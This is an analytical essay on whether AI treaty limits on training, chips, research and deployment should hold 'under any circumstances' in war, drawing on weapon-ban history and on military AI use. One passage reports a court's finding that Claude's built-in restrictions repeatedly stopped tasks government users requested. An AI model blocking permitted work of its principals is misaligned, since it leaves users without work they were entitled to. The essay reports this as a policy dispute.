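# Should AI development obligations bind "under any circumstances", as weapon bans do?

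## What absolute wartime clauses do, and which AI obligations are in question

In several disarmament treaties, the parties promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make or use a certain weapon. This kind of absolute clause keeps a prohibition in force in war as well as in peace. Researchers and campaigners now propose treaties that would limit how states and companies develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the drafters have to decide which obligations, if any, should be absolute. The choice is harder than it was for nerve gas or landmines because hospitals, banks and software firms rely on the same AI models and chips that armed forces want. Limits on them would therefore affect civilian life in peacetime and military planning in war.

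### What war does to a treaty by default

In 1817 the British High Court of Admiralty called treaties "perishable things" whose obligations dissolve at the first hostilities. Modern law is milder, and its fullest statement is the *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that codifies international law. Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty, either between the enemies or between one of them and a state outside the war. The Commission chose not to include a presumption that treaties continue, because it doubted that existing law went that far.

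That leaves room for argument, and the articles set out the steps for resolving it. If the treaty contains provisions on how it operates in armed conflict, those provisions apply. If it contains none, or they don't settle the question, the parties turn to the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation. If those fail too, the parties look at the treaty's subject, its purpose and the number of its parties, and at the extent, intensity and length of the war. A state that wants to suspend the treaty must then notify the others, which may object within a "reasonable time". After an objection, the question stays open until the states reach a diplomatic or legal settlement, which may take a long time during a war.

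Caflisch explains in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* that Article 14 allows a state that is lawfully defending itself to suspend a treaty, in whole or in part, to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with its defence. The rule is meant to prevent an aggressor from holding its victim to a treaty that helps the attack succeed. Article 15 bars the aggressor from suspending treaties to its own benefit, but only once the UN Security Council has identified it as the aggressor.

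Suppose the United States and China had agreed to cap the training of AI models, their treaty was silent about war, and one of them attacked the other. The victim's lawyers would have several arguments for suspending the treaty. It has only two parties and both are fighting, so no neutral country would lose by its suspension. The Commission's list of treaties likely to survive a war has twelve categories, including the laws of war, human rights and the environment, but arms control is not one of them. And if the victim could show that it needed a stronger model to defend its networks, Article 14 would fit its case well. Lawyers on the other side would answer that the list is only indicative and that the danger that led to the cap remains. Both positions are arguable. The bar on aggressors would be of little help, because either country could veto the finding that triggers it. The articles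 are also not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in 2011 and put off the question of a convention, so a government could dispute the rules as well as their application.

### What the absolute words add

An absolute clause is meant to block this argument at the first step. The phrase "under any circumstances" does not mention war, but no natural reading of it leaves war out, and the International Law Commission deliberately did not require a wartime provision to be express. A government can still try to get around the clause, as Ukraine did in 2025 when it declared the Mine Ban Convention suspended during Russia's invasion. But it then has to explain why a promise made for all circumstances does not apply to its situation.

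Three well-known weapons treaties use almost the same absolute wording. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Mine Ban Convention of 1997 say "never under any circumstances", and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 says "never in any circumstances". All three ban developing, producing, stockpiling and acquiring the weapon. The chemical and mine treaties also ban its use. The biological treaty does not list use, but its parties affirmed in 1996 that its first article prohibits that too. These absolute clauses therefore already apply to laboratories and factories in peacetime, as well as to the battlefield. Training an AI model is a stage of development, so a drafter who wants to bind it can cite these treaties as a precedent for the form of the clause.

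The clause makes a duty apply in all circumstances, but the treaty's definitions determine what the duty covers, so an absolute ban can be quite narrow. The clause also binds a state only while it remains a party to the treaty, and all three conventions allow withdrawal after a period of notice.

### The AI activities a treaty would restrict

Unlike anti-personnel mines, which have a single purpose, most of what an AI treaty would cover is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. The hardest case is general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks and isn't built for any one of them. A company may use a model to repair its billing software, and an army may use the same model to look for flaws in an enemy's software. Inspectors could not tell from examining the model which of the two it was for.

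Treaty proposals therefore tend to regulate the training of models by the amount of computation it takes. Training fits a model to its data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in the process. Engineers estimate this number for a language model by multiplying the number of its adjustable parameters by the number of text fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion fragments, takes about 10^24 FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a treaty requires monitoring or forbids the training. Compute measures effort and is only a proxy for capability, which is what treaty drafters care about, but a regulator can estimate it before a model exists.

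The most detailed public proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, as a likely cause of human extinction. MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025, framed as a bargain between the United States and China that other states could later join. No government has adopted it. It is still useful here because it has numbers in it, which MIRI's *Summary* sets out, and because it contains all five kinds of obligation that a drafter would have to consider:

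- Limits on training. The draft requires monitoring of any training run above 10^22 FLOP and prohibits any above 10^24. For post-training, the further training of a model that already exists, the prohibition starts at 10^23.
- Control of chips and data centres. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into monitored facilities.
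- Limits on research. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which erodes any fixed threshold. The draft would therefore restrict work on more efficient training methods and chips, while medical diagnosis and other narrow applications stay free.
- Reporting and inspection. Developers would report their code, data and expected compute to an international body, and a state that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection at short notice.
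- Limits on deployment, meaning on what people may do with a finished model. The draft bans the deployment of superintelligence. Other proposals would forbid particular uses, such as letting a model decide on an attack by itself.

These obligations depend on one another. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and developers often get about 40% of that in practice. A cluster of 16, the largest that could stay outside a monitored facility, would pass the monitoring threshold in about 18 days but would take about five years to reach the prohibited level. The training cap is therefore enforced largely through the rule on chips. If a war suspended the chip rule but not the training cap, the cap would still be law, but nobody outside the country could easily check compliance. This is one reason to consider each kind of obligation separately, and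 to distinguish a promise about a result from a promise to follow a procedure.

The thresholds are also low. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The proposed ceiling for training runs is 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of that. An absolute clause would hold a country to this ceiling even while it was under attack, though companies had already exceeded it in peacetime for commercial reasons. Drafters could set a higher ceiling, which would restrict a country less in wartime.

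### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No treaty in force limits the training of frontier AI (the most capable current models) or the computing power used for it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no such limits.

The most prominent recent undertaking in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on what they called "super intelligence". It commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The controls include continuous monitoring of models for cyber, biological and chemical threats during training and deployment, as Mahmood (2026) writes in *The AI accord leaves weapons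 out*, an opinion article that criticises the accord for omitting autonomous weapons. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so the question of suspending legal duties in wartime hardly arises.

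Washington and Beijing have come closer to agreement on the use of AI in war than on its development. In late November 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and, according to the US government, agreed that humans must stay in the loop on major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Of the five kinds of obligation, this is a limit on deployment, and it is unusual because it has little meaning outside a conflict or the approach to one. It does not cover training, chips or research. On those, Mahmood describes American policymakers who think their laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of China's and who want to extend that lead to as much as two years before they negotiate.

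The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with five protocols on particular weapons. For more than a decade, its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted those rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves the point open, as Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) links this constraint to the weakness of the outcome.

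Anyone who hopes to write "never under any circumstances" into an AI treaty can learn from how this text shrank. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafts through the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for binding rules, and so is not a neutral source, but the account of the wording is specific. At about two in the morning, the states were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

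Autonomous weapons are the AI subject most like landmines, since states build them to fight with. If the larger military powers would not accept even the word "prohibitions" for these weapons, they seem much less likely to accept an absolute limit on dual-use training. The CCW's consensus rule is part of the difficulty, and some observers now favour a process outside the CCW. The Mine Ban Convention came about that way, without the United States, Russia or China. This would be harder for a treaty on training, because the United States and China lead in AI by a wide margin and a cap that bound neither would restrain very little.

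The main objection to absolute wording is that armed forces want the same models, chips and research that an AI treaty would limit, so a state that feared defeat would break its promise or leave the treaty. Such breaches could also weaken the same wording in the weapons conventions, whose force depends on governments keeping to them in war. The main reply is that governments are most tempted to race past a safety limit during war, so a limit they could suspend then would lapse when the danger was greatest. Supporters of absolute wording add that an AI system beyond human control would endanger its makers as much as their enemy.

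## Which weapons absolute bans have suited, and why

The objection that armed forces will not give up what they need is partly a claim about history. If it is right, absolute bans should have lasted only on weapons that armies could spare. This can be checked against three studies of past bans, which also give drafters a rough test to run before writing "under any circumstances" into a treaty.

### The criteria and where they come from

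All three studies compare historical cases. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reviewed thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison and the crossbow to nuclear arms, and examined what states disagreed about in negotiations. Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve officer, identified six traits that affect whether states accept limits on a weapon: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds, how far it upsets the military or social order, and its notoriety.

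In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) identified eight factors that help an outright ban succeed. Several concern the treaty rather than the weapon. It helps if the ban is narrow and clear, if there are earlier rules to build on, and if the states that make the weapon join.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) revised both lists against cases running from ancient Hindu laws of war to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. In their account, states' desire for restraint depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against its perceived horror. Whether restraint can work depends on a clear line between what is permitted and what is forbidden, whether states can comply in practice, whether they can verify that others comply, and how many states have to agree.

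Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth all treat military value as the most important factor. Watts distinguishes weapons that win wars from weapons that give access to an enemy whom nothing else can reach. Incendiary weapons are of the second kind. They cause terrible burns and people have long campaigned against them, but they remain lawful against soldiers, largely because fire reaches people in bunkers and trenches better than the alternatives do.

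The method relies on few cases, and it can easily become circular if a weapon is judged ineffective because armies gave it up. Forecasts are a better test of the criteria. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), Crootof merged her list with Watts's into twelve factors and applied them to autonomous weapons. Only one, pressure from civil society, favoured a ban. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), Watts also thought a specific treaty unlikely in the near future. Ten years later, the review conference in Geneva could not agree even to mention prohibitions. That counts in favour of the criteria, although pessimistic forecasts about arms treaties are usually right.

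### Two bans that held

In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. As of Crootof's 2015 article, no party had broken the rule and no state had used such a laser in combat. Governments knew they were giving up little. A laser that dazzles a soldier for a moment often serves the same purpose, and US forces used such dazzlers in Iraq. Lasers for aiming stayed lawful even if they happened to blind someone. Lasers built to kill also stayed lawful, a distinction Crootof calls "morally bizarre" but explicable. Watts cites reports that the US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development at the time, though they seem to have been meant mainly for disabling optical sensors.

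The drafters also avoided having to predict how the technology would develop. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the drafters banned a purpose and left out technical limits such as the laser's power. This only works if the purpose shows in the design, as it does for a weapon built to blind but not for a general-purpose AI model.

Poison gas is a harder case because it had military uses. Even the threat of it forces soldiers into masks, which slow them down and spoil their aim. In 1899 the European powers banned gas projectiles, but not gas itself. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and the German government argued that the ban did not cover canisters. Both sides then used gas for the rest of the war. By the end they had fired 66 million gas shells, and gas had killed about 90,000 people, less than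 1% of the war's dead.

In the Second World War, all the major powers had gas but used almost none of it on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth say this was mainly because commanders had learned that gas would not decide a campaign and expected the enemy to reply in kind. The rule's simplicity also helped. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "some gas" leads to arguments over how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" is a line that two enemies can settle on without talking.

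The rules on bombing cities had no such line. In September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the warring governments to promise that they would "under no circumstances" bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany all agreed. But bombing military targets in or near cities remained lawful, and bombers were very inaccurate. In August 1940, German crews who got lost at night hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

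The ban on gas is weaker evidence for absolute clauses than it looks. The treaty in force during the Second World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, was not absolute in practice. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it, and the United States and Japan had not ratified it. Fear of retaliation was the main restraint, and governments without that fear used gas, as Japan did against China and Bashar al-Assad did decades later in Syria. The ban gained the words "never under any circumstances" only with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, long after the major armies had shown that they could fight without gas.

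### The submarine rules

Wide support and firm wording were not enough to make the rules on submarine warfare last. The traditional law of the sea allowed a warship to sink an enemy merchant ship only after stopping it, searching it and bringing the crew to safety. Five naval powers applied this to submarines in a treaty signed at Washington, the US State Department's *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6* (1922). They declared that submarines were "not under any circumstances exempt". Yet in Article IV they conceded the "practical impossibility" of using submarines against merchant shipping without breaking these rules, and therefore banned that use altogether. France did not ratify, and the treaty never took effect.

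The London Naval Treaty of 1930 revived the rules on search and safety but not the ban. It also omitted a 1922 clause that would have let courts punish offenders as if for piracy, as a defence lawyer later stressed in a speech preserved by the Nuremberg Trials Project. The rest of the treaty expired in 1936, but the submarine article had no time limit, and a protocol that year opened it to every state. By July 1938 it had 11 signatories and 37 further parties, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1938), the British parliamentary record. Germany, whose submarines had caused the problem, accepted within a month of the invitation, as a newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past reported. It also wrote the limits into its naval regulations, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*.

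Submarine crews had little chance of obeying the protocol and surviving. A submarine depends on staying hidden, and once it surfaces to give a warning, even a lightly armed merchant ship can ram it or open fire. It also has no room for the crew of the ship it sinks. Britain armed its merchant ships in both world wars, and by 1939 they could also report a submarine's position by radio. On the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rules, but within weeks his navy was making exceptions. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to Watts, no major naval power kept to the protocol.

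Scholars disagree about why the rules on submarine use failed. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have held because the line would have been clearer. Watts, drawing on the military lawyer W. Hays Parks, thinks that submarines may have been too effective for any rule to survive. Parks adds that the rules were a way to make submarines useless after Britain had failed to get them banned, which would have suited a country with a large surface fleet. Watts and Parks are more convincing. States had the chance to ban submarines in 1899, 1922 and 1930, and each time some refused because they wanted to keep them.

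The Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated the 1936 protocol, partly by having neutral ships sunk without warning in zones that Germany had declared closed. But it declined to base any of his ten-year sentence on those violations, because Germany's enemies had broken the protocol too. The judges cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and a statement by the American admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had done the same in the Pacific from its first day in the war. The protocol never lapsed, and lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), an entry in a Swedish legal database, still lists it as in force with 53 parties.

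Dönitz's case fits a wider pattern. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which he found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. An absolute clause requires a government to comply even after the other side violates it, and few governments have done so.

### Stigma or uselessness?

Campaigners for weapons bans put much of their effort into building stigma, the sense that decent armies don't use a certain weapon. It is hard to tell how much stigma adds to a ban's effect, because the most stigmatized weapons are often ones that armies can do without anyway.

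When moral objections to a weapon have conflicted with its military value, military value has usually outweighed them. Before the Washington conference, the American delegation received about 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restricting submarines and 4,000 against. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but the states that have them have kept them.

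The best evidence on the other side is the expanding bullet, which flattens inside the body. Police forces and hunters prefer it because it stops the target more reliably and is less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Yet armies have mostly kept to a ban dating from 1899, with exceptions such as American hostage rescues. Stigma and habit seem to have kept armies from using a weapon with a real use, though they give up little because ordinary bullets are a close substitute.

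The Mine Ban Convention was tested more recently, in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving. In March, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had jointly recommended withdrawal, arguing that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed to be free to choose how to defend NATO's eastern flank. Finland's government made a similar case. After the required six months' notice, the exits took effect on 27 December 2025 for the Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. Russia had never joined the convention and had laid mines widely in Ukraine. Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty rather than withdraw, because the war would have delayed its exit.

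These five governments changed their estimate of what mines could do for them. Nothing suggests that they had come to find mines less abhorrent, and they said they would still respect the laws of war. Their new estimate may be wrong. Garbino and Anctil Avoine argue in *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* that minefields give a defender only marginal help. Attackers got through even massive ones in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and 2023, and there are lawful alternatives, such as mines that a soldier sets off by wire. They see the withdrawals mainly as a signal of determination to deter Russia. If they are right, drafters have more to worry about. Frightened governments can leave a ban over a weapon of little use if they believe it works, and a study showing that mines have low military value would not have kept these five in.

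Most parties have stayed in the convention, which had 166 in August 2025 and still has more than 160. Duncan Hollis, a law professor writing in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), notes that the withdrawals are tied to a single regional conflict and that many governments still think mines do more harm than good. This is fair, but most of the remaining parties do not expect a land invasion, so they give up little by staying. Norway is a better example because it borders Russia and stayed, though its border is only about 200 kilometres long, compared with more than 1,300 for Finland's.

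The five states also withdrew lawfully, which an absolute clause does not prevent. The mine ban can continue without them because it still protects civilians in the other countries, but a cap on AI training would fail if the United States or China left.

### Has a major power given up something it could not replace?

Gas, blinding lasers and mines all have substitutes. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reports "no clear example" of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacks a ready substitute. This is the most discouraging result in the literature for supporters of an absolute limit on AI training, so it should be tested against possible counterexamples.

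Biological weapons are the first candidate for a weapon that an absolute ban has suited. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention. But it already had a replacement in nuclear weapons, which deterred enemies more reliably than diseases that act slowly and can spread back to the attacker's own side. The Soviet Union signed the convention but went on building a huge secret programme that lasted into the 1990s.

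Missile defence comes closer to being a counterexample. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles to a few fixed sites and agreed not to develop or test versions based at sea, in the air or in space. The treaty is not a clear counterexample, because the interceptors of the time could not have stopped a large attack, and both countries could rely on the threat of retaliation instead. It lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted defences against smaller missile forces.

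The treaty is still encouraging in one respect, because the two governments restricted a technology with great promise out of fear of what a race to build it would do to them both. Supporters of a limit on AI training make much the same argument. But the treaty regulated what the two sides built in peacetime, and it allowed either to withdraw if its supreme interests were in danger. It is therefore a precedent for restraint, but not for wording that has to hold in war.

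The finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues is also open to some doubt. The terms "powerful" and "ready substitute" are loose enough that a determined reader could use them to explain away nearly any counterexample. Few technologies have met both conditions, so the lack of a precedent is weak evidence that none is possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves conclude that it is too soon to say whether verified limits, a non-proliferation regime or an international monopoly is the most feasible way to govern AI. Still, an absolute limit on a technology that armies regard as irreplaceable would be new, and the mine and gas treaties are not precedents for it.

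### A checklist for drafters

These questions apply to an activity as well as to a weapon. The first matters most.

1. Can armed forces get the same result by other lawful means?
2. Would governments that expect to be attacked still think the harm outweighs the military benefit?
3. Is the line one of kind, like "no gas", rather than of amount? A compute threshold is an amount.
4. Can a commander obey the rule in combat and still do the job?
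5. Would the other parties learn of a breach in time to respond?
6. How many states have to take part, and would the ban survive if one of them left?

Clearer drafting can often improve the answers to the third and fourth questions, and inspections can help with the fifth, but neither helps much with the first.

Some warning signs appear while a treaty is still under negotiation. States may settle for rules on use because they could not agree to ban the weapon, as they did with submarines in 1930. They may attach reservations that release them from the rule if an enemy breaks it, or the rule may disadvantage one side far more than another. Later, if defence ministers in the member states most at risk begin to ask for "flexibility" while a hostile neighbour outside the treaty is using the weapon, withdrawals may follow within months.

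## How far militaries need the AI activities a treaty would restrict

Armies gave up poison gas and blinding lasers partly because they had other ways to get the same results. They may not have such alternatives to general-purpose AI. Officers already use it to pick targets and sort intelligence, and the US government has ordered its agencies to use more of it. But an AI treaty would restrict several activities, and an army that can't do without one of them may have little use for another. Even where armies could do without an activity, countries would still need a way to tell forbidden work from permitted work.

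### Two measures of dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe dual-use technologies by two measures. "Distinguishability" is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian ends. It is high for battleships and low for bacteria, and it depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions share a production process, how states deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. "Integration" is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

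When distinguishability is low, the parties need closer inspections to catch cheating. Inspections reveal more when integration is high, because inspectors who come to check one thing also see many others. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", in which the parties need intrusive inspections but can't risk allowing them.

To test this, they coded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since about 1760. Some technologies changed category over time, so there are 29 cases. They then examined, often through declassified American records, whether states reached agreements and what delayed the negotiations.

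| Type of technology | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2: long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Treaties with few verification problems |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Some treaties, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Many treaties, with limited inspections or none |
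| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 | One treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention |

A technology can move between these categories. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and the Soviets refused to let the Americans inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in silos while the space rockets stood on large open pads, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. With satellites, military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, so Soviet negotiators kept asking for a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the US Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

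The Biological Weapons Convention is the only treaty in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where they expect arms control to fail. It is also one of the three treaties with an absolute clause. Vaynman and Volpe count it in favour of their theory because it has serious verification problems, and the secret Soviet biological weapons programme supports them. But the convention also shows that governments will sometimes accept absolute wording for a technology of this kind, at least when nobody will check whether they comply.

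### Where AI falls on the two measures

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to fail, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both sectors will use them everywhere. This is an extrapolation, since their dataset covers finished weapons and platforms and leaves out inputs. In an appendix they code two inputs, semiconductors and high-performance computers, and place both in the "dead zone", where they expect arms control to fail. But they warn that including such inputs would overstate their case, because states have had little reason to limit them. Governments would have a reason to limit these inputs if they came to fear AI itself.

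Chips are the clearest case, because both sectors use the same ones for nearly everything.

Training is harder to classify. A large training run doesn't reveal whether the model is meant for military use, so distinguishability is low. A compute threshold avoids this problem, but only by restricting civilian developers too. Integration depends on where the threshold is set. Only a few companies train frontier models, and in that respect frontier training resembles uranium enrichment, which inspectors can check without seeing much of a country's other forces. At MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the treaty would cover many more developers, which weakens the comparison.

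The deployment of general-purpose models falls in the dead zone, since soldiers and office workers use the same software. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI tools becoming widespread in both office and operational systems. Particular uses, such as letting a model order an attack by itself, are easier to define but hard to observe from outside. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour rather than capabilities. They accept that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

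### What armed forces use now

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. The system collects data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources (179 sources in one command in 2024). Vision models mark possible targets on a map. An officer picks a target, the software ranks the available aircraft or missiles by time, distance and fuel, and the officer orders the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

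In the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Maven also used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, which let officers ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS credits vision models with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Vision models usually take much less compute to train than large language models, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would probably leave much of Maven's advantage intact.

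The speed of US strikes has not won the war with Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that after nearly nine months Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. Speed also doesn't correct bad information. On the first day, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that outdated intelligence was the most likely cause and that AI's part in the strike was unclear. Maven is clearly useful to the people who run it, but it has not been shown to help win a war. But governments act on what they believe, and the Pentagon has made Maven a permanent programme and asked for $2.3 billion for it and a related network in the 2027 budget.

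The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is also extending its use of commercial models well beyond targeting. In May 2026 it made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". According to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its general AI platform within five months. That figure is evidence of wide use but not of dependence, since it includes anyone who tried the platform once.

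Official policy goes further than present use. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay". Several of its terms bear on a treaty:

- Agencies must make sure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
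- They must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with suppliers that repeatedly act against this policy. Waivers can last up to a year.
- Officials had 90 days to plan for enough computing power, including new high-security AI facilities.

The memorandum does not mention treaties. But a useful military data centre would be far larger than the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. The Pentagon would see an international body that could inspect such a centre, or order it to stop work, as very similar to the outside control that the memorandum is meant to exclude.

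### A supplier that set fixed limits

The Pentagon has already fought over fixed limits on a model it was using. Anthropic's contract barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had accepted these terms, but in early 2026 it asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war on Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly ordered the department to label the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of defence work.

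The courts have disagreed about this. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the measure. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down a parallel measure, imposed under a different law, as retaliation for Anthropic's views. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's supporting record "slim". On 25 September the appeals court upheld the original measure by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting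 down unexpectedly" during operations. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

The Pentagon accepted two narrow limits from Anthropic and then treated them as intolerable, which suggests that armed forces may be hard to hold to fixed limits on AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the appeals court majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. But the majority's main point was that the president and the defence secretary, not a company, should weigh the risks. Under a treaty, the government would have weighed them itself when it agreed to the limits. Both of Anthropic's limits also concerned deployment,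 so the dispute is not direct evidence about a cap on training.

The dispute also shows that US forces could switch AI models with some trouble, but they showed no sign of being willing to work without one. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had relied on one AI supplier and couldn't easily add others to classified networks. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, even while it barred contractors from using the company. By May, it had agreements with eight other companies.

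### Evidence from China

China publishes much less about how its armed forces use AI. Its 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent" warfare was coming. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some at the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. They built it by adapting an open model from the American company Meta with 13 billion parameters.

The best evidence of actual use comes from espionage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 targets. The tool did 80 to 90% of the work, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for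 cyber policy, believes China is racing to match the best American models at finding software flaws, though this is an outsider's estimate.

All this makes it likely that Chinese commanders want much the same tools as American ones, but it doesn't show how much they rely on them. No public record of Chinese military AI use compares with Maven's record in Iran. Both the chatbot and the spying campaign used existing American models.

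### The case against any limit

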